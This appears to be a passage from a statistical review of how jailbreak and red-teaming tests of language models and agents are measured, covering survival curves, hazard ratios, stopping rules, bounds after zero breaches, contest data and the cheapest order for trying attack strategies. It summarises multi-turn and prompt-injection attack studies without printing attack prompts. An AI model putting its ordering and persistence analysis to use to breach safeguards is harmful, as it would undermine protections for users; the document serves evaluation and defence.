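The medians in the last column are misleading. A Kaplan-Meier median is the attempt at which survival first falls to one half. Survival on Llama never fell below 0.90, so its median must be more than ten attempts, yet the paper reports two. Survival on Phi-3 Mini was still 0.57 after five attempts, so its median lies between six and ten, but the paper also reports two. These figures appear to be medians over only the breached requests, leaving out the censored tests that survival analysis is meant to include. They make Llama look as quick to breach as Phi-3 Mini, although 54 of Llama's 60 requests were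 never breached. Of the eleven medians that Topol reports for models and categories, only the one for Phi-3 Mini on misinformation could be a Kaplan-Meier median.

### Why the hazard falls when the model stays the same

In Topol's results, the hazard on Phi-3 Mini averaged about 11% per attempt over the first five of ten attempts and about 3% over the last five. Topol attributes the early peaks to "a critical window where safety guardrails weaken", and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that window.

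This reading doesn't fit the experiment. Each attempt began a new conversation with a model running on a laptop, so nothing carried over and the model could not weaken or recover between attempts. A reset would only repeat what the test already did at the start of each attempt.

But the group of requests still in the test did change. As with the power law, the easy requests drop out first, so the average hazard falls. Suppose a test has 100 requests, half with a 50% chance of a breach on every attempt and half with a 1% chance.

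| Attempt | Easy requests left before it (expected) | Hard requests left before it (expected) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 49.5 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 48.5 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 48.0 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 45.7 | 1.1% |

The hazard drops from 25.5% to 1.1%, even though no request becomes harder to breach. Medical statisticians know this effect well. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an unknown genetic risk. Each patient's hazard stays constant, but the group's hazard falls because the high-risk patients die sooner. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) calls this process depletion of the susceptibles.

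Topol's results show easier requests dropping out first. Phi-3 Mini failed on 16 of the 20 misinformation requests but on only 5 of the 20 about illegal activities. Misinformation made up a third of the requests at the start but only 5 of the 34 still unbreached after five attempts. The hazard also fell within the misinformation category, where Phi-3 Mini failed on 15 requests in the first five attempts and on only one more in the next five. Differences between requests in the same category would explain that decline too.

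The misreading leads Topol to suggest that Phi-3 Mini may suit brief, monitored interactions because its hazard falls quickly. But a brief interaction consists of early attempts, when the hazard is highest. Within five attempts, Phi-3 Mini had failed on 43% of requests, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Qwen.

Stronger models show the same pattern, and its cause is again unclear. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked recent Anthropic models with an automated search that could rewrite its prompts over three rounds. Of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came in the first round, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the easy wins come first and that each model's deeper refusals are stable. The counts support the first conclusion but not the second, because the requests left for later rounds were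 harder. Requests certainly varied in difficulty: across two kinds of attack on Fable 5, 21.7% of attempts about misinformation succeeded, while none about developing software exploits did. The search also learned from refusals, so the hazard for a given request may have changed between rounds. Counts of first successes can't separate that change from the differences in difficulty between requests.

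Data from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this selection effect can be extreme. When they extended their curves beyond a hundred attempts, so many requests had never produced a breach that they added a group with a p of exactly zero to the Beta distribution. With such a group in the test, the average hazard eventually falls towards zero.

Testers can check whether a falling hazard comes from selection by continuing after the first breach and keeping every result. If the model doesn't change, each request's success rate will be about the same in late attempts as in early ones, so shuffling the order of each request's results will, on average, leave the falling hazard in place.

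If attempts are independent and each request keeps its own p, hard requests make up a growing share of the survivors, so selection can lower the average hazard but not raise it. A rising hazard therefore suggests that something changed, unless it comes from chance. Topol's data include only four breaches of Qwen and six of Llama, so chance could produce almost any shape of hazard curve.

### When attempts share a conversation

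The hazard is more likely to change when each attempt continues the same conversation, because the model's earlier replies become part of its next prompt. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied this using wrong answers in place of breaches. Nine models answered factual questions and then received up to eight follow-up messages pressing them to change their answers. The researchers kept only conversations that began with a correct answer and recorded the turn at which the model first gave a wrong one.

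The study measured how far the meaning of the user's messages moved during the conversation, which it calls drift. A sudden change from one message to the next raised the hazard of a first breach, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The total drift since the start of the conversation seemed to lower the hazard, which the study interprets as a sign that models adapt.

Selection could explain at least part of the second result. Total drift grows with every turn, so a conversation has to last to accumulate much of it. Li and colleagues' main model compares conversations at the same turn, which avoids the simplest form of this problem. They confirm the finding with a second kind of model, which uses summaries of whole conversations. If those summaries stop at the first wrong answer, longer conversations will have more total drift by construction. *PsychoPass* warns about this problem, since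 any feature that grows with the length of a conversation almost reveals whether the attack failed. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total drift failed soonest, after a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

### Counting strategies instead of messages

Talokar and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal turns by counting whole strategies. Their system, STING, tests whether AI agents will help with harmful tasks over a conversation. One language model breaks a task into steps, another prompts the agent through them, adapting to its replies, and two judges check for refusals and completed steps. A strategy succeeds only if the agent completes every step. Each strategy gets up to ten turns, and the testers try up to ten strategies per prompt, stopping at the first success.

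Talokar and colleagues ran STING with 176 prompts against five agents, all built on models from 2025. With ten strategies in English, STING succeeded on 85% of prompts for Qwen3-Next, about 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents rank in the same order at other budgets, so the area under the discovery curve gives the same ranking as the final success rates. The area would be more useful if the curves crossed or the agents all ended up near the same success rate.

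The judging was fairly reliable. When people checked 260 verdicts on completed steps, the judge had a precision of 0.99 and found 94% of the steps that people counted as complete. The confidence intervals are a bigger concern, because Greenwood's formula treats the 176 prompts as independent tests. The prompts are 44 harmful tasks in four versions each, with more or less detail and with or without the names of the tools to use. If the four versions of a task always gave the same result, there would be only 44 independent observations, and the intervals should be about twice as wide. The correct width is probably between the reported width and double that.

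### Hazard ratios between languages

Three of the agents also faced the attacks in six other languages. Talokar and colleagues compared the languages with a Cox model, which statisticians use to estimate how a factor changes the hazard. The model has the form

hazard at strategy s = baseline hazard at strategy s × e^(βx)

Here x is 1 for attacks in, say, Telugu and 0 for attacks in English, and e^β is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that a strategy is twice as likely to produce the first success in Telugu as in English if all earlier ones failed. The baseline hazard can vary freely from one strategy to the next.

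The researchers stratified the model by task, giving each harmful task its own baseline. The model compares Telugu with English only within each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the comparison.

Five of the eighteen hazard ratios had 95% intervals that excluded 1:

| Agent | Language | 95% interval for the hazard ratio | Success rate within ten strategies (English in brackets) |
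|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04 to 1.64 | 64.2% (59.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 | 65.9% (59.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 | 68.8% (59.7%) |
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 83.0% (85.2%) |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 80.1% (85.2%) |

With eighteen comparisons, about one interval should exclude 1 by chance. After a rough correction for this, only the intervals for Urdu on Gemini and Telugu on Qwen3-Next still exclude 1. The results support the paper's main conclusion that languages with less training data don't consistently make agents easier to misuse. Earlier studies had found that these languages did make chatbots easier to misuse.

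Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and found that in Telugu, Qwen3-Next often tried to help but used its tools badly, so it didn't complete the steps. The Telugu result therefore doesn't mean that the model is safer in that language. Qwen3-Next also scored slightly higher in Telugu (74.1) than in English (72.6) on a separate measure of how much of the harmful task an agent carried out.

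The Telugu row also shows how easily readers can misunderstand a hazard ratio. The success rate fell only from 85.2% to 80.1%, but the middle of the hazard ratio's interval is about 0.57, which a reader could take to mean 43% fewer successes. An attacker with ten strategies gets many chances, so a lower chance of success at each one mostly delays success. Dumas and Stensrud make the same point about medical trials, where readers often mistake a hazard ratio for a ratio of overall risks, although the two are close only when the event is rare.

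Talokar and colleagues also count a prompt as breached if an attack in any of the seven languages succeeded. GPT-5.1's rate then rises to 77.3%, from 52.8% in Hindi alone, its most vulnerable language. They conclude that an attacker gains from switching languages. But the combined rate is based on up to 70 runs per prompt instead of ten, so the extra attempts may account for much of the increase.

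### The proportional-hazards assumption

A single hazard ratio makes sense only if the ratio is the same at every attempt, which is the proportional-hazards assumption. Selection can violate this assumption even when it holds for every individual request.

Take the earlier invented test, with half the requests at 50% and half at 1%, and add a second safeguard that halves every one of these chances, to 25% and 0.5%. For any given request, the ratio of the second safeguard's chance of failure to the first's is always 0.5. For the whole group it isn't:

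| Attempt | Hazard, first safeguard | Hazard, second safeguard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 12.8% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 17.4% | 11.0% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 11.0% | 9.4% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 7.8% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.07 |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.51 |

From the fourth attempt, the second safeguard has the higher hazard for a while, even though it is the better one, because more of the easy requests remain unbreached. A tester who looked only at later attempts would choose the wrong safeguard. The effort-to-breach curves show the correct ranking, since the second safeguard has fewer requests breached by the fifth attempt (39% against 51%) and by the tenth (50% against 55%).

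Stratifying by task, as Talokar and colleagues did, removes much of this effect because it makes comparisons only within each task. It can't remove differences within a task, such as those between the four versions of a prompt if they share a baseline. Their paper does not describe a check of the assumption.

The standard check uses Schoenfeld residuals. At each first breach, the Cox model predicts the average characteristics of the breached request from the requests still in the test. The residual is the difference between the request's actual characteristics and this prediction. If Telugu has a constant effect, its residuals should show no trend from the first strategy to the last. Testers can also compare hazard ratios estimated separately for early and late attempts. In a test with few breaches, neither method is likely to detect a changing effect.

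Li and colleagues checked whether hazard ratios stayed constant over time, and the ratio for sudden drift did not. Their Cox models also predicted poorly, with an average error score of 0.34, compared with about 0.18 for accelerated failure time models. The latter assume that a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. They suit cases where the hazard ratio changes over time, but testers must choose a shape for the distribution of failure times.

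Statisticians disagree about how useful hazard ratios are. Dumas and Stensrud argue that they have no straightforward interpretation as the effect of a treatment, because the survivors in the two groups stop being comparable. Bartlett and colleagues think that a hazard ratio still describes a real effect on a population, as long as nobody reads it as the effect on each individual. Both papers recommend comparing survival probabilities at chosen times, and Bartlett and colleagues also suggest restricted means, which are closely related to the RMJD. For safeguards, that means comparing effort-to-breach curves at stated budgets and using hazard ratios only as a supplement, if at all.

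### Calibrated lower bounds for new prompts

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes a group of requests, but a developer may also want to know how many replies a particular new prompt can receive before one is unsafe. If replies are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe reply takes 1,000 replies on average, but one in ten such prompts will produce one within about 105. A cautious developer would want the lower figure, but usually won't know the chance of an unsafe reply, which is needed to calculate it.

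Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, devised a way to predict such a lower bound from the prompt and to guarantee how often it holds. For a target of 90%, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers draw many replies to each of a set of training prompts. They train a model to predict from a prompt's text how many replies it is likely to survive.
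2. For a separate set of calibration prompts, they use these predictions to decide how many replies to draw. A weighted coin toss for each prompt decides whether to draw all of them or none, which keeps the expected total within a budget.
3. They count the prompts that gave an unsafe reply sooner than predicted. To stand in for the prompts they skipped, each counted prompt gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being sampled.
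4. They adjust the predictions to be as high as possible while keeping the estimated share of failures at or below 10%.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 calibration prompts each have a 25% chance of being sampled, and 20 of the sampled prompts fail too soon. Each of those 20 counts as four, so the estimated failure rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

The researchers have to set the number of replies for each prompt before they draw any. If they kept sampling the prompts that looked dangerous and stopped sampling the others, the weights would be wrong. After calibration, a new prompt needs only one prediction and no sampling.

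The guarantee concerns a new prompt drawn at random from the same population as the calibration prompts. With a probability of about 90%, its first unsafe reply will come no earlier than the bound. The calibration set might be unlucky, so the researchers attach a confidence level to this claim and subtract a margin from the 90%:

margin = √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) ÷ n]

Here γ is the largest possible weight, n is the number of calibration prompts and δ is the accepted chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. With 20,000 prompts, weights up to 4 and a δ of 5%, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only about 83%.

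The guarantee holds for any language model and any quality of prediction, though poor predictions give low, uninformative bounds. It also holds when replies to the same prompt depend on one another, as they do when an attacker learns from refusals.

To test the method, Davidov and colleagues used 99,442 sentences from a collection designed to provoke toxic language. They gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and a classifier judged whether the completion was toxic. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget they tried, whereas the uncalibrated predictions were too cautious. The test took about 30 million replies. Most of these must have gone into training, which used 500 replies for each of nearly 50,000 prompts and did not count towards the calibration budget. Training this way would be expensive with a large model.

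The 90% is an average over all prompts and may not hold for a particular kind of prompt. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't pick out the prompts with especially high bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. They also treated the classifier's verdicts as correct, so the guarantee covers what the classifier flags, which may differ from what people would consider unsafe.

A change in the mix of prompts can invalidate the guarantee. In an example with invented figures, the bounds hold for 98% of ordinary prompts but only 18% of prompts from attackers. If attackers write one prompt in ten, the bounds hold for 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18%, or 90%, of all prompts, which meets a 90% guarantee. If attackers later write half the prompts, the bounds hold for only 58%, even though the model and the predictions haven't changed. The developer would then have to recalibrate on the new mix.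 Davidov and colleagues say that even harmless changes in how people use a model could have this effect, and they are working on methods that recalibrate continuously.

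## Stopping rules and tests that end without a breach

Davidov and colleagues had to choose the number of replies to each prompt in advance, but red teams rarely work this way. They stop when the budget runs out, when an attack succeeds or when they no longer expect to succeed, and their reason for stopping affects what they can estimate.

### Four stopping rules

The table assumes that attempts on a request are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p.

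| Testers stop | What they can estimate without bias | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed number of attempts, n | p, as breaches ÷ n, and ASR@k for any k up to n | They learn little about attackers who try more than n times |
| At the first breach, or at a fixed limit if none comes | ASR@k up to the limit | One over the number of attempts overstates p |
| After r breaches, where r is at least 2 | p, as (r − 1) ÷ (T − 1), where T is the number of attempts | A strong safeguard may take very long to test |
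| When further work looks pointless | Nothing, unless the decision is unrelated to the chance of a later breach | Nobody can correct for an unwritten rule |

With a fixed budget, the results don't affect the number of attempts, so the share that succeed equals the true success rate on average. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, uses this design, with 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Broadwater argues that adaptive red teaming, by contrast, gives no interpretable failure frequency.

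Stopping at the first breach gives a badly inflated estimate of p. Suppose that p is 10% and that testers estimate it as one over the number of attempts they needed:

| First breach on attempt | Probability | Estimate of p | Contribution to the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 8.1% | 33.3% | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 7.3% | 25% | 1.8 points |
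| 5 or later | 65.6% | 20% or less | 6.6 points |

The average estimate is p × ln(1/p) ÷ (1 − p), or about 26%, and successes on the first attempt contribute 10 of those percentage points. The bias comes from converting the number of attempts, T, into a rate, because the average of 1/T is larger than one over the average of T. T itself is unbiased, since it averages 10 when there is no limit on attempts.

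Keeping attacks because they worked once similarly inflates their apparent success rate. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 prompt injections that had each succeeded in a public competition. Many failed the second time, even against the model they had originally worked on.

Waiting for more breaches removes the bias if testers also change the formula. Under this rule the last attempt is always a breach, so it carries no information about p, and testers should leave it out of both counts. If the fifth breach comes on attempt 41, the estimate is 4 ÷ 40, or 10%, compared with a raw share of 5 ÷ 41, or 12.2%. The formula doesn't work when testers stop at the first breach. The only unbiased estimate of p is then 100% if the first attempt succeeded and 0% if it didn't, which isn't useful.

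### What zero breaches can show

Suppose that 300 independent attempts all fail. The observed success rate is zero, but p may not be. If p were 1%, there would still be a 4.9% chance of 300 failures in a row. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts this gives 0.99%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

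A limit of 1% on p still allows for a safeguard that would almost certainly fail within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.99^1000 is 99.996%). To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of a breach, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without one. A test without a breach therefore supports only weak claims about attackers who make more attempts than the testers did. Smaller tests leave higher limits. In Broadwater's design, no failures in 20 replies at the highest temperature would leave an upper limit of 14%, compared with 3% for no failures in 100 replies at temperature zero.

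The formula multiplies the failure probabilities of 300 attempts, which is correct only if the attempts are independent. If testers send three prompts a hundred times each to a filter that always returns the same result for the same prompt, they have made only three independent attempts, and the upper limit is 63%.

Even with independent attempts, p is only the average success rate of the attacks that the testers drew from. If they sampled at random from a list of old jailbreaks, the result limits the average success rate for that list only. An attacker with a new method could succeed half the time without contradicting it. FAR.AI's lower bounds in dollars also come from searches that found nothing, so they too apply only to the kinds of attacks searched.

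What a test without a breach shows also depends on how the attempts were spread over requests. Three hundred failures on one request put an upper limit on p for that request only. If the test instead made one attempt at each of 300 requests and all failed, the limit applies only to the average p, which is a poor guide to the result of many attempts at each request, as seen with safeguards A and B.

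### When testers give up on hard targets

The Kaplan-Meier estimate goes wrong if testers abandon requests because they look hard, a problem that statisticians call informative censoring.

In an invented example, half of the requests are easy, with a 20% chance of a breach on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. Twenty attempts at each request would breach about 58.5% of them. The testers plan twenty attempts, but after five they drop every unbreached hard request because the refusals look firm. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes the dropped requests would have been breached at the same rate as the easy ones that remain, so it estimates that twenty attempts would breach 97.8%. Counting the dropped requests as never breached gives 51.9%, which is too low.

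This error arises because the testers decided which requests to drop using information that predicts later results, here the tone of the refusals. Dropping requests at random after five attempts would not have caused it. The testers can correct for it by finishing the tests on a random sample of the abandoned requests. If they finish one in five, each of those counts as five in the analysis.

If a developer bans accounts whose prompts come close to working, the most promising attacks disappear from the test, so the curve underestimates the chance of a breach.

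A ban is also part of the safeguard, so testers have to decide whether to treat it as an interruption or a defeat for the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of a breach and an 18% chance of a ban (invented figures). An attacker with a single account has an 8.9% chance of a breach within ten attempts. If testers treat bans as interruptions (censoring), the Kaplan-Meier estimate of that chance is 18.3%, which is correct only for an attacker who can replace every banned account.

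### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Contests give entrants strong reasons to stop or move on. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The contest covered 22 models and 44 such behaviours. Entrants achieved more than 62,000 breaches, and every model failed on every behaviour.

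Gray Swan (2025) published each model's success rate, calculated as breaches divided by chats. Five of the 22 results show the range:

| Model | Chats | Breaches | Success rate | Chats per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 41 |
| o3 (late entry) | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% | 17 |
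| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 15 |

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gave no extra points for breaching the same behaviour on the same model twice, so entrants had reason to stop at the first breach. One set of prizes split $45,000 equally among breaches regardless of difficulty, which favoured easy targets. A smaller set went to the first person to breach all of a week's behaviours on one model, which rewarded persistence.

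Entrants who stop at the first breach lower the share of attempts that succeed, as testers did with safeguard B, but entrants who give up on hard behaviours raise it. In an invented example, attempts succeed 50% of the time on one behaviour and 1% of the time on another. If entrants keep trying each behaviour until they breach it, they average 2 attempts on the easy one and 100 on the hard one, so about 2% of all attempts succeed. If they give up on the hard one after ten attempts, the rate rises to about 9.5%. With thousands of breaches, the bias from a lucky first attempt is negligible, but the rate still depends on how long people persist with hard behaviours.

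In the published totals, the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest success rates and received the most chats, which suggests that entrants did not simply abandon the most resistant models. But the totals don't show how many entrants tried a behaviour and gave up. An effort-to-breach curve has to account for those entrants, so analysts would need every entrant's attempts in order and a record of where each person stopped.

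The leaderboard shows that a success rate per chat is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Five entrants each breached 924 different combinations of model and behaviour, out of at most 968. The tie suggests that only 924 were available. If so, all five breached every available combination, including those for the model with a success rate of 1.47%.

Two further problems make small differences in the table unreliable. Zou and colleagues warn that o3's attack success rate may be inflated because the model was added late, probably because entrants already had attacks that worked on other models. Entrants could also appeal when the automatic judge rejected a breach, but had no reason to appeal when it wrongly accepted one. For example, one entrant passed a test that required forbidden French text by having the agent repeat "week-end" 100 times.

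The data support the claim that every model could fail on every behaviour, and the more than fourfold range in success rates is probably too large for stopping habits alone to explain. But the data don't give the probability that a typical attempt succeeds, and even the overall success rate depends on the calculation. The totals give about 3.4%, while Zou and colleagues' breakdown by type of attack gives 12.7%, so the two figures must come from different ways of counting or weighting attempts.

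Zou and colleagues also ran a test with fixed budgets. They selected up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour and tried the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models. One query produced violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced them on nearly all behaviours for most models. Entrants' stopping habits don't directly affect these rates. However, the rates apply to an attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked, and they don't include the effort of finding those attacks.

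Gray Swan's later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, reduced some of these problems. The organisers gave the models random names for each entrant and listed them alphabetically, so the default target was effectively random. Most models then faced 130 to 160 attackers each. Entrants could still switch targets freely, and the researchers warn against reading the absolute success rates as measures of security in real use. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the more modest conclusions that every model failed at least once and that models differed sharply.

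In the later competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had no breaches on 24 of 37 behaviours, in about 12,000 attempts across all 37. If entrants had spread these attempts evenly, each behaviour would have received about 324, enough to put an upper limit of 0.9% on the breach rate for a behaviour with no breaches. But entrants chose their targets, so some of the 24 may have received far fewer. The judges also saw only the attempts that entrants submitted, about a quarter of the total across all models.

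### Looking at results during a test

Testers who keep checking their results and stop when they like them will often be wrong. Suppose two safeguards are equally good, and testers compare them after each of ten equal batches of attempts, using an ordinary test with a 5% error rate. The chance that at least one comparison wrongly shows a difference is about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false result is certain with unlimited checking.

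Sequential tests allow for repeated looks, and one way to construct them is as a bet. Say the testers want to show that p is below 5%. They start with an imaginary $1, and after each attempt they multiply it by

(probability of the result if p is 1%) ÷ (probability of the result if p is 5%)

A failed attempt multiplies the money by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042, and a breach multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. If p is exactly 5%, the money stays the same on average, because 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. If p is higher, the money shrinks on average. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The testers can therefore check the total after every attempt and stop as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false conclusion.

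This freedom requires extra attempts. If no attack succeeds, the testers need 73 attempts to reach $20, while a test with a size fixed in advance needs 59. Each breach adds about 39 attempts to the number they need.

Placing such bets against every possible value of p gives a confidence sequence, which is the range of values not yet ruled out after each attempt. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true p throughout the test, whereas an ordinary confidence interval offers this only for one sample size chosen beforehand. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) credits Howard and others, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, with methods for constructing these sequences. Confidence sequences don't remove the bias in the raw success rate, so testers who stop early should report the range with the rate.

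Zhou and colleagues extend the betting approach to audits in which testers choose each case based on earlier results. They define a failure as a sizeable group of inputs on which the system performs below a required standard. If no such group exists, the bets cannot make money on average, however the testers choose cases, so a large enough win is valid evidence of a failure whenever it occurs.

A pass takes longer to establish than a failure. The auditors have to show that their strategy will not settle on a failing group within a budget of m cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the m-th case, no valid test can correctly report a pass more often than it would wrongly report one. Testers can therefore announce a failure at any time, but they have to commit to a minimum effort before announcing a pass.

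Whether a system passes also depends on the auditor's skill. In simulations with a science quiz, audits using weak strategies fixed in advance often passed systems that had a real failing group. An auditor who already knew the group could detect the failure in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

### Weaknesses that nobody has found

A red team that has found several weaknesses may want to know how likely the next attempt is to expose a new one. Ecologists ask the same question about unseen species. The Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, answers it with the findings that have turned up only once:

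chance that the next attempt exposes a new weakness ≈ weaknesses found exactly once ÷ attempts

Suppose that 1,000 random attempts expose a dozen weaknesses, eight of them only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt exposes a new weakness is 8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8%, because if each attempt is set aside in turn, exactly eight of them exposed a weakness that the other 999 did not.

The estimate can be far from the truth in a small test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz for N independent samples. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N). This bound is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 5 points for 10,000, which is too loose to confirm a figure as small as 0.8%. If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero, and the upper limit from the rule of three is more informative.

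Software testers use the method in fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find ones that make other software fail. To apply it, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats faults and other program behaviours as species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that security assessors use the estimate to gauge the risk that an attacker finds something they missed, as long as the attacker has no more resources than they do and no better fuzzer.

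The calculation requires every attempt to be a random draw from the same population. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) describes the same assumption for related estimates, where the chance of reaching each part of the program must stay constant. Many fuzzers violate this assumption because they keep inputs that reach new code and alter them further. Böhme found that this practice biased estimates of how much of a program remained unexplored, though the bias shrank as discoveries slowed. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives a limit on how many random tests are worth running, but excludes fuzzing and other searches guided by feedback.

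Red teams adapt even more. If the testers in the example repeated each of the eight attacks that had worked once, no weakness would have a count of one, and the estimate would fall to zero even though they had learned nothing about undiscovered weaknesses. If they instead avoided repeating anything that worked, as a contest may encourage, nearly every finding would have a count of one and the estimate would be too high.

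Testers also need to decide when two breaches count as the same weakness. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) cites this difficulty and the lack of independence as reasons why 300 hours of fuzzing without a finding reveal little about the vulnerabilities that remain. Jailbreaks pose the same problem, since almost none are unique if testers group them into a few broad strategies, and almost all are if testers count every wording separately.

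*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) combines the Good-Turing idea with betting. The method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. Testers can check this limit after every session and stop when it is low enough. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The limit fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average. Even though it allows repeated checks, it was tighter than a standard Good-Turing bound that allows only one.

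The method ignores how harmful a failure would be, so a very rare but catastrophic one could remain. Testers can choose tasks adaptively if they know how likely they were to pick each task and how common it is in real use. They can then weight each result to correct for the difference. A person improvising jailbreaks can't supply those probabilities, so their results can't be corrected this way.

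## How the order of attack strategies changes the result

A person improvising jailbreaks also chooses what to try first. If attackers try every strategy on a list, the order changes how much effort each breach takes but not which requests they eventually breach. Two teams that use the same attacks in different orders can therefore report the same final success rate but very different effort-to-breach curves.

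### Three strategies in two orders

In an invented example, an attacker has three strategies for one request:

| Strategy | Chance of a breach (p) | Cost | p ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| A | 30% | 10 | 0.03 |
| C | 50% | 40 | 0.0125 |

The strategies are independent, so the failure of one does not change the others' chances of success. The probability that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5%, so the final success rate is 68.5% in any order.

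The attacker stops at the first breach and pays for a later strategy only if the earlier ones have failed. The average costs of two orders are

B, A, C: 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.63 × 40 = 35.2

C, A, B: 40 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.35 × 1 = 45.35

The chance of a breach within a given budget differs even more:

| Budget | B, A, C | C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 11 | 37% | 0% |
| 40 | 37% | 50% |
| 50 | 37% | 65% |
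| 51 | 68.5% | 68.5% |

With a budget of 11, the first attacker succeeds 37% of the time and the second cannot finish a single strategy. With a budget of 40 to 50, however, the second attacker is ahead, so the order with the lower average cost is not better at every budget. The comparison also changes if testers count strategies instead of cost. Starting with C then gives a success rate of 50% after one strategy and 65% after two, compared with 10% and 37% for B, A, C.

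### The cheapest order for independent strategies

B, A, C has the lowest average cost of the six possible orders because it sorts the strategies by p divided by cost, highest first. The same rule works for any number of independent strategies. The proof compares the average cost before and after swapping two neighbouring strategies.

Take an order in which strategy i comes directly before strategy j, and let R be the probability that everything before them fails. Together they add R × [cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × cⱼ] to the average cost. With j first, they add R × [cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) × cᵢ]. The first amount minus the second is

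R × (pⱼ × cᵢ − pᵢ × cⱼ)

This difference is negative, so i should go first, exactly when pᵢ ÷ cᵢ is greater than pⱼ ÷ cⱼ. Swapping i and j doesn't affect the expected effort spent on the other strategies. The attacker has already tried the earlier ones, and needs the later ones only if i and j both fail, which is equally likely in either order. If the strategies don't run from the highest ratio to the lowest, some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total expected effort. The order with the lowest expected effort must therefore run from the highest ratio to the lowest.

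In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon proved a more general version that also covers steps that must be done in a certain order. A preparatory step that takes 5 units of effort and never breaches anything has a ratio of zero. If it makes possible a strategy that takes another 5 units and works 60% of the time, the pair has a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 10, or 0.06, and should come before A.

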